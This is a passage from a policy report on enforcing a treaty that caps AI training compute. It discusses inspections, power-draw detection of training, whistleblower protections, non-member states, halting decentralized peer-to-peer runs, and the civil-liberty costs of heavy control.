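The memory limit matters because memory determines how large a model each site can hold. Rahman recommends the same limit and estimates that it would make an illegal project use about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality. The limit would also raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half.

Chips in different places count as one cluster if their owners network them to work together. Executive Order 14110 had no such rule and counted only machines in one data centre. The rule makes it illegal to divide a large cluster into small linked ones, but officials still have to find the links. There would be a great many in a run the size of Grok 4's, whose 146,000 H100s would fill more than 9,000 clusters of 16, not counting the extra computing that so many replicas would need.

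### Inspections

The treaty provides for permanent monitoring of declared facilities and "challenge inspections" of suspicious ones. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such visits a year. As a precedent, the United States and Russia agreed to up to 18 nuclear inspections a year from 2011. If a project had a hundred sites in one country, 20 visits would reach only a fifth of them. However, Rahman expects even a single site to yield evidence about the others. Rahman also recommends inspecting suspected sites together, because some training methods let a run continue after losing a site.

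The treaty's voting rules are a serious weakness. Challenge inspections need the consent of both the United States and China, so each could veto inspections on its own territory. Each country would also run its own verification programme, but would have to rely on intelligence gathering if the other refused access. Both countries have many chips, so this gap matters more there than it would elsewhere.

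Inspectors inside a facility must also tell training apart from the use of an existing model. Proposed methods include installing cameras, rerunning a sample of the declared work, and measuring electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested electricity measurement on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Synchronous training repeats a cycle of work at every step, and the facility's power consumption rises and falls with it. Their software tracks this cycle even when its pace drifts.

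When the operator did not try to hide, the software detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight kinds of disguise was effective. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the software detected at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small training experiments, the disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same loss.

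These results are encouraging for a cheap device that does not rely on the operator's honesty, but they need confirming in real data centres. The method might also work at one site of a divided run, since each replica still trains in regular steps. But somebody has to know about the site before installing a meter, and the meter can't show whether other sites are training the same model.

### Protection for whistleblowers

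A project with hundreds of sites needs many more employees and suppliers than one with a single site, and any of them could report it. Rahman points to a US programme for financial crime, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. By May 2026, the US Senate had passed a bill to offer similar incentives for reporting violations of chip export controls. Rahman would extend such incentives to reports of unauthorised training runs.

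The treaty would go further than financial rewards by cancelling confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations and having member countries offer asylum to informants and their families. These measures might help where the government itself is hiding the run, but informants would still take a great risk, and Rahman rates such programmes as weak against states.

This is probably the easiest measure to start. It needs no new technology, works for chips already in use and hardly burdens people with nothing to report. It would add little in a permissionless run, because such a run isn't secret.

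### Why watching internet traffic is a weak method

Governments could also look for the data that sites exchange during training. But most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer can see roughly how much data passes between two addresses, not what it contains. Low-communication training methods have reduced that amount so much that it no longer stands out clearly from other traffic. Rahman therefore considers this a poor way to find a run. A cloud company could detect a run more easily than an internet provider because it also knows which customer is sending the data and how many chips that customer is using.

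Limiting everyone's connection speed would hinder divided training, but it would also disrupt ordinary life and business. Rahman rejects it for that reason.

### If one country stays outside

An agreement has a large gap if a country with many chips does not join. That country would not have to register its chips or admit inspectors, and it could train a model itself or host sites for someone else's project. Even 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would be enough for a run the size of Grok 4's, and about 300 H100s could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.

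Scher and colleagues would have treaty members refuse to sell chips and chip-making equipment to non-members. A non-member's existing chips would become outdated within a few years, so its computing capacity would shrink relative to other countries'. This gives most countries a reason to join, since members could keep buying chips and using them under supervision. The ban would put much less pressure on a country that can make its own chips. China already makes some AI chips, which is one reason the treaty could hardly work without it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the others, the next developer might catch up within a couple of years.

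If refusing to sell chips were not enough, members could impose sanctions, and the proposal doesn't rule out stronger action to disrupt a project. Such action could cause a conflict. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a mixed precedent. It has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without joining, and North Korea acquired them after leaving.

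An agreement with gaps would still help against companies and private groups in its members' territory, but it would do much less to reassure one government about what another was doing.

### Stopping a run already under way

If one company controls a run, a government with authority over the company can order it to stop. The draft treaty would give a technical body the power to pause an approved run that showed worrying capabilities, and would require governments to halt any illegal run they discovered. Future chips, unlike existing ones, might also let governments stop a run directly. Under a proposal called offline licensing, a chip would work only while it had a valid licence, so a regulator could stop it by refusing to renew the licence.

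Many decentralized runs also have somebody who could stop them. For example, Covenant-72B relied on one validator and one storage company, and a government order to either could at least have interrupted the run.

A true peer-to-peer run would have no central operator who could be ordered to stop it. In the design that Kryś and colleagues describe, the participants' machines start tasks themselves, and newcomers get their instructions from those already taking part. A court could order any contributor in its jurisdiction to disconnect, but that contributor could not stop the rest.

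If governments shut down 30% of the machines in such a run, the others would continue at about 70% of the original speed, so the remaining training would take 1.4 times as long, or less if new machines joined. To end the run, governments would have to act together in most of the countries involved, or find and shut down something that all the contributors depended on, such as a payment system.

This problem has not yet arisen at large scale, because the largest open runs still have central services. But some developers say they want full decentralization, and Kryś and colleagues report that people in the field recognize the "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

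Stopping the training doesn't remove copies of the model that participants already hold. Governments would have another chance to intervene if somebody offered the model to many users from a data centre, but developers are also working on peer-to-peer systems for running models.

### The case against heavy control

#### Surveillance of ordinary computing

Milton Mueller's objection that AI computing is just computing becomes more serious as training gets more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Governments would have to lower the threshold for monitoring clusters just as fast to keep the same control over what people could train. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would fall below a single H100 within three years, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher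 and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

Their alternative, restricting research that makes training more efficient, also has serious drawbacks. The restrictions would cover methods for training dangerous systems outside monitored facilities, which could include much of the work on DiLoCo and its successors. Publishing or teaching prohibited research would be illegal, and officials could interview researchers and track where they worked. American law has imposed similar secrecy on nuclear weapons research since 1946, even on information that private citizens produce, and the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

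Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom. A company that built a superintelligence and kept control of it, they say, might leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. How strong their argument is depends on how likely one thinks it is that superintelligence is possible and fairly near. Anyone who doubts this would be accepting definite restrictions to avoid a speculative danger. The safeguards are also incomplete, since the treaty would concentrate considerable power in the American and Chinese governments.

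Milder measures are easier to justify, such as checking the identity of customers who rent thousands of chips and protecting people who report violations. These affect few other people and make sense even if ordinary misuse is the only concern.

#### The value of shared training

Heavy control could also prevent useful kinds of decentralized training. Kryś and colleagues point out that there is far more private data, including conversations, security camera recordings and data from cars, than data on the public web. Owners who would never give this data to an AI company might let a model train on it where it is. Leaving the data in place does not guarantee privacy, however, because a model can memorise parts of what it learns from, so a project would need further protection for sensitive records.

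Shared training could also give more people access to capable models and part ownership of them. Individuals and smaller countries would then depend less on a few companies, which Kryś and colleagues see as a possible defence against economic and political disempowerment. Epoch AI thinks decentralized projects could lead to larger open models. But people who want to misuse a model would also have access, and nobody can recall a model after its parameters have spread.

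Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralization by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do by other means. They do not take a side on whether it is good overall. If decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and society has time to develop defences, governments may not need to intervene. Scher and colleagues are less confident about defences, because some threats, such as biological weapons, may be much cheaper to create than to stop.

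The case for restricting the open runs completed so far is weak by the standard of marginal risk. Covenant-72B performs about as well as models that anyone could already download in 2024. The case would be much stronger if a permissionless run produced a model well ahead of those that companies publish.
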